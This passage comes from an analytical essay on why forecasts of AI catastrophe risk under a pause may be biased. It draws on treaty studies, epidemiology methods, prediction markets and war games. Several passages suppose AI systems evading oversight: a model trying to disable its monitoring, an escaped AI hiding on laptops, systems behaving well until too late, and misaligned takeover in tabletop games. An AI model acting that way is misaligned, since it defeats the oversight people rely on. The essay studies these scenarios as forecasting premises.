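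Much of that difference appeared before countries signed. About four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and from then on these countries behaved much like those that had already signed. The IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so signing partly reflected a change that had already happened. Von Stein concludes that the commitment had little effect of its own. An earlier analysis had adjusted for measurable differences and still found a large effect, but she argues that it could not adjust for things nobody can observe directly, such as "political will". Political will also defines the rungs of Greenblatt's ladder of plans.

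Her critics accept the problem but dispute its size. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), argues that a treaty can both select well-behaved countries and improve their behavior, and that her statistical method relies on strong assumptions.

The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also hard to assess. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 13 statistical studies of the treaty, six of which link it to less proliferation. Some members never wanted a bomb and gave up nothing by joining. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by comparing members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. The matching may have missed the most important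 difference, whether a government wanted a bomb, because governments that want one have reason to hide it. But CSIS notes that a missed factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

It is less clear that the countries that sign are the capable and stable ones. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval at home makes a rival's intentions harder to read. Her opening example is the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which followed the Iran–Contra scandal and a midterm defeat for Reagan, whose advisers disagreed about whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, likewise finds that arms control is possible when relations are tense as well as when they are better.

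*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers another explanation, one that has little to do with competence. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose a country's military weaknesses, and if they do, no deal is possible. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered large warships, which each side could count by spying. If the same constraint decides whether rivals agree on AI, a pause would mainly show that inspectors can count chips without learning military secrets. That is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, so this constraint would distort the risk figure much less than competence would.

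In some fields, the countries that join treaties are the worse-behaved ones. Washington Monthly describes a study in which Lupu found that governments with worse human rights records join human rights treaties more readily, which makes the treaties look harmful. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, note that democracies generally join environmental agreements more readily, but suggest that democratic leaders may avoid the most binding ones because their voters would punish them for breaking the terms.

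Restraint in biology has usually followed an alarm. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, influenza researchers announced a voluntary moratorium in January 2012, after two teams altered bird flu viruses so that they could infect mammals. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in response to safety lapses earlier that year (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). But a government needs some capacity to discover such lapses and control the funding, so the 2014 pause was a sign of both danger and competence.

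*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports a survey of 39 countries' rules on gene editing that would pass to future generations. Twenty-five banned it by law, and four, including China, banned it through guidelines, which are easier to break. In China, the scientist He Jiankui edited a gene in embryos to protect the children from HIV. One case proves little, but it fits the idea that countries with firmer restraints are safer in other ways too. Leading scientists then called for a moratorium, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, so here too the alarm came before the call for a pause.

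### What a verified AI halt would demand

The proposed AI pauses would require much more of governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a halt led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require official approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips (by 2025 standards) outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would track down existing chips, and inspectors would have continuous physical access to them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

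Someone who learned that such a halt was working would learn much more about the governments involved than someone who heard that one company had stopped for two weeks. For now the two powers are a long way from inspections. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, say that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. If so, the 30% of capable worlds in the example may be too high.

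There is even less evidence about companies. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses the commitments on a slowdown that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms made in September. Both companies known to have paused this year did so after their own models misbehaved, which makes them look riskier than average. But they also checked their systems closely enough to notice and then told the public, which makes them look more careful. Two companies are too few to show whether the risk or the care matters more.

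### Lasting until the pause

To illustrate the second error, suppose that every world has a 2% risk of catastrophe each year for 20 years. At the end of year five, half of the surviving worlds begin a pause, which again has no effect on the risk.

| Of 10,000 worlds | Number | Catastrophes in years 1–5 | Catastrophes in years 6–20 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4,520 | 0 | 1,182 | 26.1% |
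| No pause | 5,480 | 961 | 1,182 | 39.1% |

Counted from the end of year five, the risk is 26.1% in both groups. The whole difference between them comes from the 961 worlds that had a catastrophe before then, all of which count as "no pause" because they had no chance to pause.

A later pause makes the error larger. If the same worlds paused after ten years instead of five, the figures would be 18.3% and 43.6%. If every surviving world paused, the "no pause" group would contain only catastrophes, and its risk would be 100%.

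This applies only to catastrophes that rule out a pause, such as a takeover by AI systems. A catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, as in the LEAP survey, would leave most governments in place, and they might well halt AI in response. Some pauses would then follow the catastrophe, which would raise the risk given a pause.

### Steroids that seemed to save lives

Epidemiologists call survival bias "immortal time bias", because patients had to survive until their treatment began to count as treated. In *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, Samy Suissa explains it with a study by Sin and Tu of inhaled steroids for the lung disease COPD. Sin and Tu followed 22,620 patients over 65 for up to a year after they left hospital in Ontario. They classed the 11,481 who filled a steroid prescription within 90 days as users and the rest as non-users. Users died at a lower rate, with a hazard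 ratio of 0.71.

The study counted a patient who died a week after going home, before filling a prescription, as a non-user. It counted a patient who filled one after two months as a user from the first day, including the two months without the drug. To show the size of the error, Suissa rounded the study's numbers to 12,000 patients in each group, with 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among non-users. Each group contributed 9,000 patient-years, the total time its members spent under observation.

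If users waited 45 days on average for their first prescription, 1,500 of their patient-years should be counted with the non-users. Users then have 1,000 deaths in 7,500 patient-years, and non-users have 1,400 in 10,500. Both rates are 13.3 deaths per 100 patient-years, so the hazard ratio of 0.71 becomes a rate ratio of 1.00 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.08).

The 45 days was an assumption, so a second test that used actual prescription dates is more convincing. Suissa's team repeated the study on 979 patients in Saskatchewan. The hazard ratio for death or return to hospital was 0.69 with the original method and 1.00 when patients counted as users only from their first prescription. In TORCH, a randomized trial of 6,112 patients, deaths were about as common on the steroid alone as on a placebo (hazard ratio 1.06, confidence interval 0.89 to 1.27).

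The correction doesn't always work as well. *Validation of Methods to Control for Immortal Time Bias* tested several methods on data from 3,928 diabetes patients in Hong Kong, using heart-protecting drugs that had a ratio of 0.92 in trials. Moving the waiting time to the non-users, as Suissa did, made the ratio far too high. Leaving that time out gave 0.89, much closer to the trial result.

### How much of the danger comes before a pause

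The size of survival bias in a pause forecast depends on when the danger comes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month burst of AI progress that carries a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. About three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when the systems are most capable. These figures are illustrative inputs, not estimates.

If a pause that did nothing to reduce risk began at month 15 in half the surviving worlds, the risk would be about 65% given a pause and 81% given none. If the same total hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, the figures would be 21% and 85%. Survival bias is therefore a smaller problem for a forecaster who thinks the worst danger still lies ahead when a pause begins.

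Governments must also still be able to impose a pause. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways they could lose that ability and rates five almost impossible to reverse. One is the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe or help someone build one that could. A world that halts AI in 2035 has probably avoided these events as well as catastrophe, so it is likely to be safer than other surviving worlds.

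Specifying how long the pause lasts selects even more strongly for worlds where a pause is easier to sustain. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so in Gan's model a country that cheats in secret catches up faster over time, and the other side has less time to respond. In his main example, a voluntary agreement can last almost 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last almost 32 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, it can't start at all. "Catastrophe given a five-year pause" therefore refers to worlds where monitoring is cheap or something else holds the deal together, just as the long-term hormone users were women who had tolerated the pills.

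The basic form of survival bias probably has little effect on the published forecasts. Lifland's estimates start every plan in early 2029, so they all share the same time zero. Kokotajlo's 15% counts risk from the start of a deal, while his overall figure may count it from today. But at a risk of 2% a year, the wait until 2029 would account for only about five percentage points. The bias would matter much more for a pause that begins in the mid-2030s.

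### When the errors cancel

Alarm raises the risk figure given a pause if danger is visible, while capable institutions and survival usually lower it. A simple model can combine alarm and institutions. As in the alarm model, 40% of worlds have hard alignment. Independently of that, 30% have capable institutions, and the pause still has no effect on risk. Hard worlds are ten times as risky as easy ones and pause five times as often. Capable worlds are a third as risky as the others and pause ten times as often.

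| Kind of world | Share | Chance of a pause | Risk, with or without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment, capable | 12% | 50% | 20% |
| Easy alignment, capable | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Hard alignment, less capable | 28% | 5% | 60% |
| Easy alignment, less capable | 42% | 1% | 6% |

The true risk is 22.1% whatever governments do. The risk is 21.8% given a pause and 22.1% given none, so the two errors almost cancel, and a forecaster unaware of them would get nearly the right answer by luck. Small changes to the inputs stop the errors from cancelling, and each row below changes one input.

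| Change | True risk | Risk given a pause | Risk given none | Error in the pause figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 21.8% | 22.1% | Almost none |
| Capable worlds pause only twice as often as others | 22.1% | 32.9% | 21.7% | Upward |
| Capability cuts risk by a quarter, not two thirds | 25.5% | 37.9% | 24.2% | Upward |
| Hard worlds pause only twice as often as easy ones | 22.1% | 16.9% | 22.4% | Downward |
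| A quarter of catastrophes come before a pause can begin | 22.1% | 17.3% | 22.6% | Downward |

The second row would fit Vaynman's account of arms control, in which political upheaval brings about deals that calm, competent governments might not. The fourth would fit Kokotajlo's hidden failures, in which dangerous systems behave well until it is too late. Survival bias can also limit how much alarm matters. In the last row, the risk given a pause would rise only to 22.2% even if easy worlds never paused.

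The model's assumption that danger and competence are independent is probably wrong. A capable government is more likely to notice that alignment is hard, because it runs tests and reads incident reports. Alarm would then be partly a sign of competence, and a dangerous world with weak institutions would be less likely to pause than its danger alone would suggest. That would lower the figure further.

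The direction of the bias depends on four things nobody has measured: how much more likely capable governments are to pause, how much their competence lowers the risk without a pause, how closely alarms follow danger, and how much of the risk comes before a pause could start. Research on treaties shows that this kind of selection is common, but its direction varies between fields, and its size for trade payments or nuclear weapons is a poor guide to its size for AI.

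The likely direction of the error depends on the kind of pause, though. A company or government that stops for a few weeks after an incident needs little capacity and is responding to bad news, so the figure for such pauses is more likely to be too high. A ten-year verified agreement would demand a lot from the governments involved throughout, so its figure is more likely to be too low. If so, a president deciding whether to sign Plan A should expect a risk somewhat higher than Kokotajlo's 15%.

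## Which of medicine's remedies can be used on pause forecasts

Like forecasters, epidemiologists seldom know how strong a confounder is, but their remedies let them get a usable answer anyway. Those remedies are applied to patient records, and nobody has records of worlds in which AI was paused. Using the remedies on a pause forecast therefore means changing either the question the forecaster answers or the terms on which someone pays for the answer.

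### Betting on a pause

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. A conditional prediction market adds a second event and refunds every trade if that event doesn't occur. One market might pay $1 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2050 and refund trades if there is no pause by 2030. A second market would pay on the same catastrophe but refund trades if there is a pause by 2030. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that governments could choose policies by comparing such prices, a system he calls futarchy.

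These prices estimate conditional probabilities, which can differ from interventional ones. Anders Huitfeldt's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) shows this with an imaginary election between Clinton and Bush, at a time when North Korea's leader may launch a nuclear attack. The world is in one of seven equally likely states. In four of them the leader stays in power. Clinton and Bush each win two of these, and one of each candidate's two ends in an attack. In the other three, rebels overthrow the leader and nobody attacks, and Clinton wins one and Bush two. The choice of president doesn't affect whether there is an attack in any state. Yet an attack follows in one of the three states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so traders would price it at 33 cents under Clinton and 25 cents under Bush. The interventional probability is two in seven, or 29%, for both.

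In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the blogger Dynomight makes the same objection to a real market, though its traders bet only internet points. The market implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks traders probably did expect a no-fly zone to cause escalation. But the same prices could appear if a declaration only revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks.

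In the alarm model, well-informed traders would price catastrophe at about 24 cents with a pause and 17 cents without one, the same figures that made a helpful pause look harmful.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a 2025 reply to Dynomight, Hanson accepts that such errors occur but thinks they arise only when traders set a price, new information then comes out, and somebody uses that information to decide. He works through two versions of Dynomight's coin puzzle. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organizer flips whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pays $1 for heads, and refunds all trades on the other coin.

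Coin A is slightly better. But if the organizer reveals coin B's nature before the market closes, a contract on B has almost no downside. If B is a heads coin, traders bid the contract up, the organizer flips the coin and the contract pays. If B is a tails coin, traders bid the contract down and everyone gets a refund. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, traders bid B far above A.

In the second version, each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market settles immediately and an equal chance that the organizer reveals coin B. Half the time, the market settles before the reveal, and a B contract is worth 59 cents on average. The other half, it pays $1 with probability 0.59 and otherwise returns its price, U. The fair price solves U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41U), which gives about 74 cents. If the market settles early, the organizer flips B, the worse coin, whose contract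 is priced 15 cents too high.

A pause market open today resembles that second version. Traders don't know whether alignment is hard, an incident may reveal it, and governments will decide afterwards. Hanson's solution is to announce when the decision will be made, let people with inside information trade, and read the prices just before it. If the date is uncertain, he would run a new market at each possible decision point, with "wait" as a third option. The logic is sound, because if traders already know everything the decision-makers know, they learn nothing new about the danger from the decision. In the alarm model, a market held after everyone had learned that alignment was hard would give 30% with a pause and 50% without, the right figures for that world.

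This could work for a treaty with a scheduled vote, but it would have worked badly for the company pauses of 2026. OpenAI's rule gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss an alert, and the employees who know most about an alert presumably have contracts that forbid them to bet on it. Governments would also hold classified information. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also argues that serious distortion is rare, and that his example, a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, is a deliberate worst case. But pauses seem closer to the worst case than to the typical one, because the companies acted on incidents that outsiders mostly heard about later.

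### Settling some decisions by lot

Dynomight's preferred fix is to copy the randomized trial. The decision-maker promises to roll a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker does as she likes, including following the market. On 20, the bets count and a coin flip decides whether to pause. Since bets pay out only when the coin flip decided, traders have no reason to think about why a pause happened, and the prices estimate the interventional risk.

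Researchers who design such markets have reached similar conclusions. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), always taking the option with the best forecast doesn't always reward honest forecasters, while a partly random rule can. The random element can be small, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes such a rule for markets that predict which scientific findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the work. Repeating every study would cost too much, so the organizers might give each a 5% chance of being repeated and multiply the payoffs by 20 for those chosen. On average, an honest bet then earns as much as it would if every study were repeated.

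Under this scheme, the decision-maker must sometimes do what she thinks is wrong, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. A government that would otherwise pause, and that adopts Dynomight's die, skips the pause one time in 40. In the alarm model, skipping it adds 9.2 percentage points of risk, so using the die adds roughly 0.23 points on average. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, that would be nearly two million expected deaths. No government is likely to accept that for a better forecast, and traders who doubted that it would follow the die would go back to betting on the reasons for a pause.

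Hanson proposes a more limited version, in which the decision-maker randomly rejects about 5% of the changes she was going to make and never adopts a change she was going to reject. This is sensible where the status quo is safe and changes are risky. Supporters of a pause think continuing AI development is riskier than pausing, so in their view his version would sometimes randomly cancel the safer option.

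Randomizing doesn't fix another weakness of markets on catastrophe. A trader who expects an AI takeover has little reason to bet on one, since there may be nobody left to pay out. *Proxy Forecasting* proposes paying forecasters to predict measurable stand-ins for the consequences of each option, which would partly solve this problem. These payments don't depend on which option is chosen, so no lottery is necessary. For a pause, stand-ins might include how fast a rival's models catch up or how many hidden flaws auditors can find in a year. Somebody would still have to judge how those measurements bear on the risk of catastrophe.

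Companies could run small randomized trials. After an ambiguous alert, a developer could randomly choose whether to stop a training run for two days or two weeks, then count the problems that staff found in each case. The results would be little help in predicting the effects of a ten-year treaty, but they would give some evidence of whether people use a pause well.

### War games with the deal assigned

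In the AI Futures Project's tabletop games, players sometimes arrived at a pause themselves and sometimes started with an assigned deal. Most of the 100 or so games began a few months before AI systems could automate AI research. Over six or seven turns covering about a year, players did what they thought their government, company or AI system would realistically do. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these open-ended games usually turned into a race. By the end, superintelligent systems were typically in a position to take over.

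In roughly four of the games, the governments agreed to shut down AI development and start again slowly, because an AI had escaped. It was moving between groups of laptops while the police hunted it, and one or both governments were running a secret project on smuggled chips. The players ran out of time, so nobody knows how those games would have ended.

Comparing these four games with the other open-ended ones would show that international shutdowns go together with rogue AIs, because the players stopped in response to something that had already gone badly wrong. Kokotajlo says that leaders in the games often let things get out of hand, reversed course after a specific incident, and were usually too late. Digoxin looked deadly for a similar reason, because doctors tended to give it to sicker patients.

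About ten of the games began with an informal handshake between Washington and Beijing, so the deal did not depend on an incident. These games went better on average, but Kokotajlo describes about three failures. In roughly two, the governments limited computing power without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AI systems, so alignment research made little progress over several years. Then a new administration "let off the brakes", and misaligned systems took over. In the third, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

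The organizers assigned only an agreement in principle. The players still had to negotiate the details of the pause and could choose not to go through with it. The comparison therefore resembles the intention-to-treat analysis of the hormone trials, which counted women in their assigned group even if they stopped taking the pills. It estimates the effect of agreeing in principle, whether or not the players later weakened or abandoned the deal. That estimate is useful to a president, who can also only start the process, but it doesn't show what a well-kept pause would do.

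The handshake also brings goodwill. Two leaders who have just agreed to slow down are less likely to fight over Taiwan or hide a project from each other, whatever happens to AI development. So the organizers assigned a likely confounder together with the treatment. A better design would randomize separately whether a pause is in force and how much the two leaders trust each other. Some combinations would be awkward to play, such as a pause between enemies, but those games would show how much the pause does by itself. A third random draw, made in secret before play, could determine whether the AI is misaligned, which the person playing it now decides.

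If three of the ten games ended badly, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of bad endings runs from about 7% to 65%. The group would need about 90 games of each type to distinguish reliably between a 50% rate and a 30% rate, and it has played close to 90 in total.

Running more war games would reduce only the chance error. Unlike a drug trial, which measures a drug's effect on the body whether or not doctors understand it, a war game measures what its players and organizers believe would happen. If they all overrate treaties, the results will be biased in favor of treaties however many games are run. Games are better for finding mechanisms that nobody had planned for, such as the compute limit that left too few people able to do alignment research.

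### Asking at the same level of alarm

Adjustment, the remedy researchers use most when they can't randomize, is easier to apply to pause forecasts. The forecaster's client asks for the risk with and without a pause, assuming other conditions are the same, above all the level of alarm. This replaces the usual request for the risk given a pause.

The question has to hold fixed whatever governments respond to when they decide whether to pause, but it doesn't have to state how hard alignment really is, which nobody would know. The model with hidden danger shows why. In it, an alarm sounds in 20% of worlds and the other 80% look calm, though alignment is hard in a quarter of the calm ones.

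| | Share of worlds | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| No alarm | 80% | 11.25% | 18.75% |
| Weighted average | | 13.8% | 23.0% |

The bottom row gives the correct interventional figures, even though the "no alarm" row mixes easy worlds with very dangerous ones. When there is no alarm, governments are equally likely to pause in either kind of world, so a pause is not evidence about the hidden danger.

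The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* has already used questions of this form. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if AI had the same ability but models had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory. The last two estimates differ only in the precautions, so their ratio of 0.32 is much closer to an interventional figure than a comparison of safe and unsafe worlds would be. It may still slightly overstate the safeguards' effect, since a respondent could picture a government that requires screening as more competent in general.

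A question about a pause could read:

> Suppose that by January 1, 2029, two leading AI companies have each reported that a model in training tried to disable its monitoring, and outside testers have confirmed both reports. No government has secret evidence of anything worse. The US and China have negotiated a treaty that would impose a five-year halt, with inspections, on all training runs larger than those already completed. The treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate. (a) If it gets exactly 67 votes and takes effect in March, what is the probability that, before 2050, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity? (b) If it gets 66 votes and fails, what is the probability of such a catastrophe before 2050?

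The forecaster would answer the same two questions for a world with no incidents and for one with a deadly accident, and would separately estimate how likely each level of alarm is. The adjustment formula then combines the answers. A president in 2029 could skip the formula and use the two answers for the world she is in.

The single vote substitutes for a coin flip. Dynomight credits Hanson with the idea of election markets that pay out only if the vote is very close, when chance more or less picks the winner. The weakness, Dynomight notes, is that a narrow result can matter in itself. A treaty that passes with 67 votes is probably easier for the next president to abandon than one that passes with 90, so answer (a) describes a fragile pause.

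The question includes the clause about secret evidence because digoxin's prescribers knew things the databases didn't record. If the question left out what intelligence agencies know, a forecaster would be right to treat the treaty as a hint that the agencies know something alarming.

Other confounders need the same treatment, and each one multiplies the number of questions. Three levels of alarm, three states of US–China relations and two kinds of American government make 18 kinds of world, and each needs two risk estimates and a weight. Huitfeldt raises this problem for markets that adjust for confounders. Ten yes-or-no confounders would make 1,024 kinds of world and require 2,048 markets, and nearly all of those markets would end in refunds. He also expects traders to disagree about which confounders to include.

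The weights can also be wrong. Most participants in the biorisk study thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model could do so by April 2025. Experts who were wrong by five years about AI's current abilities may be just as wrong about how much alarm to expect in 2029. Publishing the separate answers is safer than publishing only the average, because readers can then reweight them as events unfold.

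### A target trial for a pause

Many errors in observational studies come from careless design rather than confounding. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero. They recommend target trial emulation, in which the researcher writes down the randomized trial that would answer the question, then analyzes the records to match it as closely as possible. *Target Trial Emulation*, a guide for researchers on bowel disease, dates the term to 2016 and the first use to the 2008 reanalysis of the nurses who took hormones.

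No one could run the trial below, but that doesn't prevent a forecaster from using it to say exactly what a figure means.

| Part of the trial | For a pause forecast |
|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Worlds that reach January 1, 2029 without an AI catastrophe or a pause already in force, and in which people still direct AI research |
| The pause | By June 30, 2029, the US and China halt training runs above a stated size for five years, with inspections |
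| The alternative | No such agreement by June 30, 2029; companies may still stop single runs for up to a month |
| Assignment | By lot, among worlds with the same alarm, governments and relations between them |
| Time zero | January 1, 2029, for both groups |
| Follow-up | Until the end of 2050, even if the pause collapses or a later one begins |
| Outcome | AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years |
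| Comparison | Risk under the two assignments, whether or not governments stick to them |

Each row removes one reason that two forecasters with the same beliefs might give different numbers. The second row separates a verified five-year halt from a two-week stop at one company. The third row matters as much, because the benefit of a pause depends on what it replaces. Lifland compared Plan A with companies racing at nearly full speed, which is the worst alternative. The same plan would look less beneficial if compared with strict national regulation.

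Follow-up has to allow for later pauses in the alternative group. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of catastrophic risks expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. For them, "no pause in 2029" leaves a good chance of a pause in 2032. A respondent who took it to mean no pause ever would give a higher risk, and the two would seem to disagree about AI when they had interpreted the question differently.

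The six months allowed for the agreement create a risk of survival bias. Hansford and colleagues call such a window a grace period and give the example of surgery within six months of a lung cancer diagnosis. A patient who dies in the second month, before any operation, fits both "surgery within six months" and "no surgery". Counting all such deaths as "no surgery" would repeat the mistake of the Ontario steroid study. One solution is to copy each patient's record into both groups and stop following a copy when the patient departs from that group's plan. An early death then counts in both groups. Researchers reweight the remaining patients, as Hernán and colleagues did with the nurses.

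The error can be large. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. A careless analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which looks like a large benefit. When the investigators designed the analysis to imitate a trial, the ratio was 1.12, consistent with the real trial's result.

A forecaster can follow the same rule by counting any catastrophe between January and June 2029 in both figures. In the earlier example, where a pause with no effect began after five years in half the surviving worlds, the risk was 26.1% with a pause and 39.1% without. If catastrophes in the first five years count in both groups, the risk over 20 years is 33.2% in each.

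Target trial emulation has a fairly good record in medicine. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations with the randomized trials they imitated. The correlation between their results was 0.58, and 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation followed the trial's design most closely. In 79% of pairs, the difference was no bigger than chance would explain. But 93% of the pairs concerned drugs, and the review excluded policy interventions because they are complex, depend on their context and are hard to standardize, all of which is also true of a pause.

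The method also does not address confounding unless the researcher adjusts for it. In the table, that adjustment falls under the row on assignment, and a forecaster can meet that row's requirement only by imagining that the two groups of worlds are alike.

### Slowdowns with unrelated causes

When researchers cannot randomize treatment or measure the confounders, they sometimes look for an instrumental variable, something that changes who gets the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. In heart attack care, researchers have used the distance from a patient's home to a hospital that can perform a particular procedure. People who live nearby get the procedure more often, and if they are no healthier than those who live farther away, any difference in survival must come from the extra procedures.

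For AI, the equivalent would be a slowdown that happens for reasons unrelated to the danger. Suppose any slowdown has the same effect as a pause in the alarm model, and a rule on chip exports makes a slowdown 20 percentage points more likely in hard and easy worlds alike. The share of worlds that slow down rises from 26% to 46%, and the overall risk falls from 18.88% to 17.04%. Dividing the fall in risk by the rise in slowdowns gives 1.84 / 0.20, or 9.2 percentage points. This equals the true effect of a pause in the model, and the calculation doesn't require knowing how difficult alignment is.

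Real chip rules don't fit these assumptions well. The first assumption is that the rules are unrelated to the danger, but governments restrict chips partly because they worry about what rivals could do with advanced AI. Some recent controls have targeted particular systems. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That directive covered use, so it was not a pause on development, but a rule aimed at two named models presumably reflects what those models can do.

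Chip rules must also affect risk only by slowing development. The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China plausibly also worsen relations between the two countries that would have to negotiate a pause, encourage China to build its own chip industry, and change who leads by slowing one side more than the other. Any of these effects could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe even if the total pace of AI progress stayed the same.

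Even a clean instrument based on chip shortages would measure the wrong kind of slowdown. Kokotajlo explains in the interview that limiting research alone leaves the danger of a compute overhang, while limiting chips doesn't, because developers who want to race must first spend a long time making them. But a chip shortage also makes some safety methods harder to use. He gives the example of an alignment method that works well but needs ten times as much computing power, which developers with plenty of chips could adopt after a year or two of growth. The effect of a chip shortage is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a pause on research.

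An earthquake that shut down chip factories would at least meet one condition for a natural experiment, since earthquakes don't depend on progress in alignment. Such shocks could help answer narrower questions, such as whether companies short of computing power cut safety research before or after other work. They can't show how a pause affects the risk of catastrophe, because there have been no AI catastrophes to count.

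### How strong a confounder would have to be

A last resort is to accept that some confounding remains and calculate how much would be needed to overturn the result. Psaty and colleagues did this for calcium channel blockers. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, expresses the amount needed as one number.

A confounder can distort a risk ratio only if it has links to both the treatment and the outcome. Let a be how many times more common the confounder is among the treated than the untreated, and b how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. The most it can inflate the risk ratio is by a factor of ab / (a + b − 1). The E-value is the strength that both links would need, if they were equally strong, to produce the whole observed ratio. Setting a and b both equal to E, and the factor equal to the observed ratio RR, gives:

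E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the alarm model, the chance of catastrophe was 23.8% with a pause and 17.2% without, so the pause seemed to raise the risk by a factor of 1.385. The E-value is 1.385 + √(1.385 × 0.385), or about 2.1. A confounder could therefore explain all the apparent harm if it were 2.1 times as common in worlds with a pause and made catastrophe 2.1 times as likely.

Hard alignment easily passes that test. It is present in 77% of the worlds that pause and 27% of those that don't, a factor of 2.8, and it multiplies the risk by ten. Together these could inflate the observed ratio by up to 28.5 / 11.8, or 2.4, so the true ratio could be as low as 1.385 / 2.4, or 0.58. The true ratio in the model is 0.60. A forecaster who believed only that worlds where alignment is hard are much more likely to pause, and much riskier, could therefore have concluded that the figures were no argument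 against pausing.

In the published forecasts, risk is several times lower under a slowdown, so the risk ratio is below 1. One therefore takes the reciprocal first, and the confounder becomes something more common in worlds without a slowdown, such as weak institutions.

| Comparison | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: Plan A against a full-speed race | 0.37 | 4.8 |
| LEAP experts: slow against rapid progress, by 2100 | 0.2 | 9.5 |
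| Greenblatt: Plan A against Plan E | 0.09 | 20.9 |

Weak institutions could explain away the LEAP ratio only if they were 9.5 times as common in the worlds with rapid progress and also multiplied the risk by 9.5. A single confounder is unlikely to be that strong, so the experts probably do believe that slower progress is safer.

The E-value is misleading for Greenblatt's figure, which looks the most secure, because it assumes that political will is linked as strongly to the plan as to the risk. His plans are ranked by political will, so every Plan A world has plenty of it and Plan E worlds have almost none. The link to the plan is therefore as strong as possible, and the link to the risk needs to be only 10.7, the reciprocal of the unrounded ratio, to explain the whole difference in risk. Political will would still have to cut the risk more than tenfold without any help from the extra time,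 which seems unlikely.

Much weaker confounders could still shrink the benefit enough to matter to a president. In the invented example, capable governments pause ten times as often and face a third of the risk. Confounding that strong could shift a ratio by a factor of about 2, which would raise Lifland's 0.37 to as much as 0.77. Plan A would then remove about a quarter of the risk instead of almost two thirds. His assumption that every plan starts in the same year may already exclude some of this confounding, so 0.77 is a pessimistic limit.

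The E-value deals only with confounding. It doesn't cover survival bias or detect a forecaster's mistaken beliefs about what a pause does. The strength of each link is still a matter of judgment, but people who disagree about pauses can argue directly about how much more often a well-governed world would pause, and how much safer it would have been even without a pause.

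## Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

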